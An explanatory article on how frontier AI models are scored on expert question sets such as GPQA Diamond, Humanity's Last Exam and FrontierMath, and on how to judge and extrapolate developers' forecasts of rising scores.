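# Forecasts that frontier AI models will keep improving on expert-level exam questions

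## Expert question sets and how models are scored on them

An expert question set is a fixed list of exam-style questions written by specialists, each with a single answer that can be marked right or wrong. Developers, the companies that train large AI models, test their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on these sets and publish the score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The best-known developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have also repeatedly predicted future scores, usually saying that their models will do markedly better on PhD-level questions within a year or two. When judging such predictions, it helps to know where the questions come from and how answers are marked, because both affect the score more than one might expect.

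Three question sets come up often. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. FrontierMath has a few hundred very hard mathematics problems.

Developers have practical reasons to report such scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report released with the model in September, credits it with "improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". Outsiders can't do much with that description, but they can at least use a score on a shared exam to compare the model with last year's and with a competitor's. The exams are also cheap to run because software marks them. When the research group Epoch AI began publishing test results, it started with GPQA Diamond and a mathematics set because they were convenient to run, widely used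 and still hard enough to separate the models.

Models keep getting close to the maximum score on the exams used to test them. The standard exam used to be MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering a broad range of academic subjects. Leading models were scoring above 90% on it by the time Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented a replacement in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). That leaves fewer than ten points to gain, some of them on questions with wrong answers in the key, and two models of quite different ability can score only a point apart. This is called saturation. GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath were created so that exams would again have room for higher scores.

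### How a model takes a test

The model's developer or an outside group runs a program that sends the model one question at a time, in a prompt that contains fixed instructions, the question and any answer options. Models now usually write out long reasoning before giving a final answer. The program searches the text for an answer in the required form, compares it with the answer key and awards one point or none. Nobody grades the reasoning in these tests, so a correct answer earns the full point even if the argument for it is bad.

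Even this simple procedure can be run in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each gave the model different instructions, with only some asking it to think step by step. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. Formatting also affects scores. Epoch AI's software gave no credit unless the reply contained the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, and a few older models failed to produce this so often that they scored around 15%, well below what they would have scored by guessing.

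A model's output is partly random, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on another. Evaluators therefore run the whole test several times and average the results. Between 8 and 32 runs is usual for GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI, while Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, test code that the UK government hosts, defaults to four. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. For a model that scores 65% on a single run, the standard error is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 198, or about 3.4 points, so a two-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions.

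An ordinary score allows one try per question, even when it is averaged over several runs. Some published figures instead count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds, which raises the score a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it solves the problem at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on one try has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries.

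Two other settings can change a score by more than most models differ from each other. One is how much the model may do before it answers. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, said in a comment on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the high-scoring run involved extremely long reasoning and that the public could not get that performance from the model. The other setting is how refusals are scored. Claude Fable 5 declines some biology and chemistry questions for safety reasons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and at 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

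On GPQA Diamond, developers' figures are mostly close to independent ones. For example, Epoch AI lists a published score of 86.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured 84.8% in its own runs. The gap was larger for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published 65%, while Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, and Epoch AI could only guess that the prompt or settings had differed.

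### GPQA and the score a guesser gets

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They designed the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person with a search engine but no training in the field should still fail.

A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, with four options. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer revised it. A third specialist then tried the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from outside the field tried it with unrestricted use of the web, spending more than half an hour per question on average. A question probably has one correct answer if the specialists agree with the writer, and answering it probably takes real knowledge of the field if the outsiders fail.

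The main set has 448 questions, and the 198 with the best results in this process form the Diamond subset. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, states that Diamond questions are those that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The actual rule was slightly looser, since a question could also qualify if one specialist got it right and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Human answers decided which questions went into Diamond, and no AI model had to get a question wrong for it to be included.

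Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so random guessing will get about 25% right. This chance score is the bottom of the benchmark's useful range. Across the 198 questions, the score from guessing has a standard deviation of about three points, so any score between roughly 19% and 31% is hard to tell from guessing.

Because a model can expect to score 25% by guessing, a raw percentage also overstates how much it knows. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, GPT-4, which scored 39% on Diamond when the set came out, knew about 19% of the answers. The formula is crude, since a test-taker who can rule out two options does better than chance without knowing the answer, but it gives a fair idea of how little knowledge a score in the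 thirties reflects.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the questions that models fail

Two American organisations, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in early 2025. They invited questions from anyone with the expertise and offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The set includes questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions. About 41% of the questions are mathematics, and the rest cover subjects including chemistry, law and classical ballet.

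Humanity's Last Exam differs from GPQA mainly in using AI models to screen questions. Before a contributor could submit a question, the website tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all frontier models at the time, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening.

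Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions from 0 to 5 and sent comments back to the contributors. In a second round, the organisers and their best reviewers chose the final 2,500 questions from about 6,000 candidates. The reviewers mostly judged whether a question was precise, difficult and original. Some wrong answers got into the key because reviewers did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The filter also let wrong answers through, because it marked a model wrong for giving the true answer to a question whose key was wrong.

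The first scores were very low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These scores partly measured how far AI was from human expertise, which is how people quoted them, but they were also low because the same four models had been used to filter the questions. Each question was included because most or all of them had just got it wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on the set published in *Nature*, calls the low scores "partially by design".

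The effect was strong enough that GPT-4o scored lower on HLE than random guessing could. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, so a program that picked options at random and left every other question blank could score up to nearly 5%.

The filter models scored above zero mostly because of the randomness described above. A question that a model gets right one time in five has a four-in-five chance of passing that model's filter, and the model will still get it right one time in five once it is in the set. The first few points on HLE are therefore partly noise, and Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

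The filter can't fully explain the low scores. xAI's Grok 2 wasn't used in the filtering and still scored 3.0%. DeepSeek-R1, which also wasn't used, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. So the questions were hard for models of that generation, which had learned from much the same text and tended to have the same gaps. Because the organisers had removed nearly everything such models could answer, a score of 3% doesn't measure the share of expert questions in general that they could answer.

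One of the published samples shows what the questions are like and how the marking works. It concerns hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail-lowering muscle attaches. The question ends: "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone? Answer with a number." (A sesamoid is a bone that sits inside a tendon.)

The test program sends the question to the model with an instruction to reply with an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second AI model, o3-mini, then marks the reply. It receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, with instructions to extract the final answer and decide whether it matches the correct one, without solving the problem itself or arguing for a different answer. If the correct answer were 7 (an invented example), a reply ending in "7" or "seven"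 would earn the point. A reply ending in "6" would not, and neither would "6 or 7", because any ambiguity counts as wrong. A good explanation with no final number would also earn nothing. The stated confidence does not affect the score. The organisers use it separately to check how well models' confidence matches their accuracy.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with over 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, asked for new, unpublished problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that guessing without doing the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of success. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier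 4 as research-level mathematics. The set has had 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, since a revision in June 2026 corrected or removed many faulty ones. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of them private. Every problem has a known answer, unlike those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them.

A model taking FrontierMath works under looser conditions than on the other two exams. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full instructions. The model may write and run Python code, and it has up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each problem. It submits its answer as a short Python function, which the evaluator's software runs to compare the output with the key. The model earns one point for a correct answer and none if it answers incorrectly or runs out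 of tokens.

FrontierMath leaves out proofs, which are most of what mathematicians write, because a program marks the answers, and a program can compare two numbers but can't easily judge a proof. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, argues that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write, and that many such problems come down to a familiar idea plus careful calculation.

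OpenAI, whose models are tested on FrontierMath, paid for the benchmark's development and commissioned 300 of the original questions, which it owns. At launch, it had access to all the problem statements and most of the solutions, while its competitors did not.

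## What developers have predicted and how to tell whether it came true

To mark a forecast right or wrong, one has to know its quantity, threshold, date, test conditions and probability. The made-up forecast "the top HLE score will pass 60% by the end of 2027" has a quantity, a threshold and a date, but no test conditions or probability. Some models score twenty points higher on HLE when they are allowed to search the web, so two people could disagree about whether the same model had passed 60%. Forecasters prevent such disagreements with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

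The probability also matters because two forecasters may both say that an event "could happen" when one thinks it nearly certain and the other gives it one chance in three. If it doesn't happen, only the first was badly wrong. Even when forecasters give numbers, checking them takes many forecasts, because events with a one-in-three chance happen fairly often.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, has all five parts. The answer will be the top figure at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day in the HLE column of a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's two organisers. Forecasters spread their probability over seven bands, from under 40% to 75% or more. The top figure was 38.3% in early February, just before the question opened. The first forecasters put 34% on a final figure of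 50–55%, 45% on 55–65%, 21% on 65–75% and nothing on the other four bands.

People often conflate three claims about future models, though some could turn out false much more easily than others. The safest is that scores will rise. The highest score on a fixed exam can't fall unless someone changes the questions or the answer key, and it rises whenever any company's model beats it, even slightly. Predicting that a score will pass a given number by a given date is riskier, because models may improve too slowly to reach it in time. The claim that models will be "PhD-level" becomes a claim about scores only when someone specifies which test to use and what mark a person with a PhD would get on it.

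### What developers have said

The best-known prediction came from Mira Murati in June 2024, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Speaking at Dartmouth's engineering school, she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said the next couple of years would bring "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, she gave a date only when the interviewer asked for one: "A year and a half, let's say", or roughly December 2025. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), gives the timing only as "in coming years".

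Murati was right if the specific tasks include answering GPQA Diamond questions. On 11 December 2025, almost exactly eighteen months after the talk, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, well above the 81.2% that Anthropic had quoted for human experts. But Murati didn't name any tasks, so one success is enough to make the prediction true, and it's hard to think of a failure that would make it false. Around the same time as the talk, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the next generation of models would probably pass PhD qualifying exams. That prediction is easier to check because universities set and mark such exams, although The Decoder's report doesn't mention a particular exam or date.

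Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, gives the best scores on GPQA's hardest section as 38.8% in November 2023, 59.4% in June 2024 and 77.3% that September. Anthropic then predicted that as models improve, the potential for misuse "is likely to continue on a similar scaling trend". It's hard to know what a similar trend would be, because a GPQA score can't go above 100% and misuse potential has no agreed unit. Anthropic added that models still gave would-be attackers only a little more help than existing software and the internet did. GPQA scores did keep rising, but that doesn't show that the potential for misuse followed a similar trend.

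The same article cites an earlier warning by Anthropic that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons within two to three years. The warning dates from about late 2023, so that period ends in late 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the cybersecurity risks were now real, citing the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, and that biological risks might soon follow. Many outsiders may agree with him about cybersecurity, but Anthropic never said how large a risk would count as real, so it can decide for itself when its forecast has come true.

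Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in August 2025 that the new GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). The remark describes a product rather than making a forecast, and it is much broader than Murati's prediction, which was about specific tasks. GPT-5 scored only 25.3% on HLE in the organisers' tests, which is hard to reconcile with expertise in any topic, even allowing for how they chose the questions. Altman came closer to a forecast when he said that scaling laws "absolutely" still held and that "order-of-magnitude" improvements lay ahead, but he gave no measure or date for them.

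A month earlier, Elon Musk had said that Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI, surpassed advanced graduate students in every subject. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reports that Musk admitted it sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet made any scientific discoveries. xAI described those discoveries as only a matter of time, but without a deadline that prediction cannot be proved wrong.

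In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that if scaling laws continue for another year or two, we are "likely" to get what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws are the observed patterns by which models improve as companies use more computing power on them. If no such AI exists by then, someone could still defend the forecast by saying that the scaling laws had stopped holding. To rule that out, people would need to agree beforehand on how to tell whether the laws had held.

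| Statement | Quantity | Threshold | Date | Test conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati, June 2024 | Intelligence on "specific tasks" | "PhD-level" | About December 2025 | None | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Potential for misuse | None | None | None | "Likely" |
| Altman, August 2025 | How GPT-5 feels to talk to | "PhD-level expert in any topic" | Already true, in his view | None | None |
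| Amodei, June 2026 | General ability | "A country of geniuses" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold | None | "Likely" |
| Good Judgment Open, February 2026 | Highest HLE score | Seven score bands | 18 December 2026 | The Center for AI Safety's own tests | A percentage for each band |

### Did a model pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025?

None of these company leaders named a score, but Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, did. When they released the exam in early 2025, o1 had scored 8.0%, and the best model they listed, o3-mini, had scored 13.4% on the questions without images. They nevertheless called it "plausible" that models could exceed 50% by the end of the year. They specified a quantity, a threshold and a date, but not whether models could use tools such as web search, whether a score on part of the exam would count, or who would do the measuring. These gaps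 may affect whether the forecast counts as correct, because several companies reported scores within about a point of 50% that year.

At the end of June, halfway to the deadline, all reported scores were still below 30%, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Less than two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called a version named Grok 4 Heavy the first model to score 50% on the exam. It scored 50.7% on the questions without images, and xAI let it search the web, run code, and work on several lines of thought in parallel. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives lower figures from the same launch: 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy.

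Leaving out the image questions probably can't explain the whole gap between Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% on all questions and its 50.7% on text-only questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions, which leaves 342 with images. If both scores came from the same run, Grok 4 Heavy got only about 5% of the image questions right. Ordinary Grok 4's published scores with tools were 38.6% on all questions and 41.0% on text-only questions, which implies about 23% on image questions. The 50.7% run may also have used more computation per question.

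The next score above 50% came in November from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Its *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports three scores for the model of that name on text-only questions: 23.9% without tools, 44.9% with tools and 51.0% in "heavy" mode. In heavy mode the model makes eight attempts at once and combines them into one answer. This is stricter than counting a question as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeds, because the model has to work out which attempt is right.

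Moonshot AI also disclosed that it blocked the model from visiting Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, because pages there might reveal HLE answers. Without the block, the model scored 51.3%. The footnote's placement suggests that this run used the ordinary setting with tools. If so, access to Hugging Face raised the score by more than six points.

On 11 December OpenAI published the year's last scores near 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro got 36.6% without tools and 50.0% with web search and Python. Phan and colleagues had written "exceed", so a score of exactly 50% would not meet their forecast. A single run on 2,500 questions that rounds to 50.0% could have 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correct answers. Only 1,251 is more than half, so on this reading the forecast may have depended on one question.

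The organisers' own table was very different. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center runs every model itself so that the figures are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still led with 38.3% on 2 February 2026, a month after the deadline. A University of Sydney article (2026) lists GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5% in January, close to the 24.8% and 25.4% their developers had reported without tools. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured Kimi K2 Thinking at 22.3% without tools, against Moonshot AI's 23.9%. So there's little sign that anyone inflated a result. The developers mostly advertised what their models could do with tools and extra attempts, whereas the outside tests were narrower.

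| Rule for resolving the forecast | Relevant score | Over 50% by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' figures count, with tools, parallel attempts and text-only questions allowed | 50.7% (Grok 4 Heavy), 51.0% (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Yes, from July |
| Developers' figures count, with tools, but not on text-only questions | 50.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | No, or by one question |
| Developers' figures count, without tools | 36.6% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | No |
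| Only the Center for AI Safety's own table counts | 38.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) | No |

I think the forecast missed, on its most natural reading. It appears in Phan and colleagues' paper soon after a table of scores for models that answered without web search, and "accuracy on HLE" would ordinarily mean accuracy on the whole exam. But the sentence doesn't rule out tools, so it could still be argued that the forecast came true. It was also quite a good guess about the speed of progress, since even on the organisers' table the top score rose from 8% to 38% in about a year.

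Writers have disagreed about whether the 50% forecast came true, not always noticing that the answer depends on how it is judged. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* quotes the forecast and gives the highest score up to 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which would make the forecast a miss. xAI's announcement seven months earlier suggested that it had already come true. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the organisers' paper that *Nature* accepted in late November 2025, omits the forecast but keeps the remark that models tend to go quickly from near-zero to near-perfect scores.

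Scores still depended on test conditions in 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the text-only questions, using an older Claude model when Fable 5 refused to answer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* gives the same model 46.8%, which is in a range that Good Judgment Open's first forecasters had given no chance. Scale AI, the other organiser, keeps a separate leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam. By autumn 2026 it listed one model clearly above the forecast's threshold, at 54.8% with a margin of error of about two points, so by that measure the forecast came true less than a year late.

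The exam has also changed. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a revised set with corrected questions and harder replacements for some easy ones. Anyone making a forecast about HLE now needs to specify the version.

### What the speakers stand to gain and what they can see

All the company leaders quoted above stood to gain from being believed. Altman made his remark about GPT-5 in a press briefing the day before the launch, when OpenAI was reportedly discussing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) tied the Grok 4 launch to a race with OpenAI and Anthropic and to the "wild expectations" of investors. xAI was also selling the model behind its 50.7% figure through a $300-a-month subscription.

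Anthropic's interests are partly political. It published the GPQA figures in an article where it urged governments to act within eighteen months, and fast progress would strengthen that case. Amodei's essay came out with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and he wrote that Anthropic would spend substantial money supporting them.

Amodei wrote in an essay that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI has an image problem which better marketing could fix. Warning that a product may soon endanger the public would be unlikely to attract customers. But the same essay predicts that AI will probably become the main source of military and economic power for any nation that has it, which an investor could easily read as a reason to buy. So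 readers can't tell from how alarming a forecast is whether the speaker's interests have shaped it.

Forecasters with an interest in the outcome can still be right. Phan and colleagues had interests too: the Center for AI Safety campaigns about the dangers of AI, and Scale AI is an AI data company. Their forecast was still more useful than the developers' because it included a number and a date.

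Company leaders can reasonably reply that they know things outsiders don't. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that people inside AI companies were seeing continued progress on "as-yet undisclosed systems and results". That is surely true, because developers train and test models before releasing them. OpenAI released o1 only three months after Murati's talk, so she may already have seen early results when she predicted PhD-level performance. xAI has described a similar case. While working on Grok 3, its researchers noticed trends suggesting that they could greatly expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They used this to build Grok 4, and xAI described the trends only once the model was ready. An xAI employee who predicted a jump in scores that spring would have known more than any outsider extrapolating from published scores.

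But this advantage probably doesn't last long. Results from a model that has already taken the test are very useful for predicting scores in the next few months, and much less useful for predicting scores in two years, when the leading models will be ones that nobody has trained yet. Companies also choose which private results to hint at, and they have little reason to mention a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't see the unmentioned results.

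A company that trusted its private results could publish a forecast with a score, a date and a probability, and say who would run the test. It wouldn't have to reveal how the model works, though it would give competitors some idea of its plans. Without such forecasts, outsiders have to judge company leaders as a group by how their past predictions that gave a date have turned out.

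## Extending the trend in past scores

People outside the AI companies can't test unreleased models, but they have several years of published scores, and the simplest forecast extends those. The argument is that scores on expert question sets have risen steadily since 2023 and nothing has broken the trend, so they will keep rising. This method doesn't require a theory of why more computing power and training should raise scores. It also produces a number and a date, which most of the company leaders' predictions lacked, but the number depends heavily on which past scores the forecaster uses and what curve they fit to them.

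### Scores since 2023

The table below gives scores for some leading models on GPQA Diamond and on HLE without tools. Anthropic quoted the first three GPQA figures in 2024. Most of the figures from June 2025 to February 2026 come from Google's tables comparing its models with competitors', in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). HLE came out in early 2025, so its organisers tested the two oldest models in the HLE column some time after their release.

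| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 4.1% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 21.6% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 26.5% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 37.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 34.5% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 44.4% |
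| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 46.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 46.1% |
| Autumn 2026 | Top model on Scale AI's leaderboard | – | 54.8% |

The GPT-6 Astra score is from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, lists the Gemini 4 Argon score and credits it to an October 2026 run by Epoch AI. The last two HLE scores are from Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam.

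The best GPQA score rose by 38.5 points in the ten months to September 2024, but by only about 19 in the next two years. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a list of developers' own figures, has five leading models from February to April 2026 between 93.6% and 94.4%, a difference of less than two questions. The newest of the five, GPT-5.5, has the lowest score. Evaluators then began to drop the exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its combined index on 4 September, calling it saturated, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is now an archived page whose top three models scored between 94.7% and 95.5%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, has a section on HLE but none on GPQA. A forecast in spring 2026 that the GPQA record would keep rising would have been correct, but the record rose by only about four questions.

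HLE leaves more room for improvement, but its scores are harder to compare. The Center for AI Safety scored Claude Fable 5 at 46.8%, while Artificial Analysis scored it at 55.5%. The model refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, so its score depends partly on how testers treat refusals. A trend line that ends at 46.8% gives a noticeably different forecast from one that ends at 55.5%.

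### Why a percentage can't follow a straight line

Forecasters usually assume that exam scores follow an S-shaped curve, because a rising straight line would eventually pass 100%, the highest possible score. On that assumption, scores rise slowly while models can answer only the easiest few questions, fastest when they can answer about half, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

The standard S-shape is the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. Converting each score into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, makes *a* and *b* easier to find because the logistic curve becomes a straight line. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3, so a rise from 88% to 95% counts as the same amount of progress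 as a rise from 50% to 73%. This makes some sense, because both steps multiply the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7.

Suppose someone in September 2024 wanted to predict the best GPQA score for December 2025 using only the scores of 38.8% from November 2023 and 77.3% from September 2024.

- **Straight line.** The score rose by 3.85 points a month. Fifteen more months would add about 58 points, for a score of 135%.
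- **Logistic curve.** The log-odds rose from −0.46 to 1.23, or 0.168 a month. Fifteen more months would bring them to 3.75, which converts back to about 98%.
- **Logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling.** Guessing gives 25%, and faulty questions may keep even a perfect test-taker below 100%, say at 95%. The forecaster first rescales each score to its position between the two limits, *q* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.70, which gives 19.7% and 74.7%. The log-odds of *q* rose by 0.249 a month and would reach 4.81, so *q* would be 99.2% and the score about 94%.

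In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2%. The third method came within about two percentage points, but it deserves little credit. A curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two data points, so the fit leaves no error for judging whether it's the right kind of curve. A forecaster in 2024 would also have had little reason to pick 95%, which looks natural only because scores later levelled off near there.

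The projection depends almost entirely on the choice of ceiling, because each curve has nearly reached its ceiling by December 2025. With the same floor and a ceiling of 100%, the projection is 99%, which is worse than the plain logistic curve. With a ceiling of 97%, it is 96%. The 95% figure was probably a little too low, since two models have now scored above 96%.

HLE is a harder test of the method because its scores were still far from any plausible ceiling. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 8.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% eleven months later. A plain logistic curve through those points gives 50% for February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%. For November 2026 it gives 83%, but the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 54.8%. Assuming a ceiling of 80% lowers the November projection only to 72%. Unless a model missing from that leaderboard has done far better,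 either HLE's real ceiling is much lower than 80% or progress on the remaining questions has slowed a lot.

### Forecasting general ability first

A single exam provides few data points for a forecast, because only a few models set records on it and scores approach the maximum after a year or two. Some researchers therefore forecast in two steps. They first predict a general measure of ability that has no upper limit, then convert that prediction into a score on a particular exam.

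Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this approach with direct extrapolation. They tried two general measures. One was the first principal component of the models' test scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For the first step, they fitted a straight line to the general measure against release date, using only record-setting models. For the second, they fitted a logistic curve from the general measure to the test score. They could use every model for this second fit because they assumed that the relation between ability and score is the same for weak and strong models.

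To test the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models with scores on six tests, including GPQA, into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points. This is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

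| Starting from | Direct to score | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Computing power used in training | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Predicting a general measure first, then using it to predict the benchmark score, cut the error by a quarter to a third when the forecast started from the date. But the improvement isn't reliable, since predicting from computing power through Elo was the worst method. The comparison also relies on few record-setting models, and some of the periods it predicted were only two months long. The backtest provides little evidence about the next year or two, the period developers usually discuss. Even the smallest error, about eight points, is larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro's GPQA score and 100%.

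Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. They forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. They expected models to match the human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is too wide to be of much practical use, but it fairly reflects how much a trend in a handful of scores can establish.

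### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a general measure of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and draws on 59 tests, including GPQA Diamond and HLE. Epoch AI notes that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test spans the whole period. But some models have scores on both older and newer tests, and the index uses this overlap to put all the tests on one scale.

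The index gives each model an ability θ, and each test a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*. A model's expected score on a test is a logistic function of *a*(θ − *b*), and software searches for the values of θ, *a* and *b* that best reproduce all the known scores. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second test gets a higher difficulty. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting had an index value of about 142 and scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems, but only 19% on FrontierMath. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

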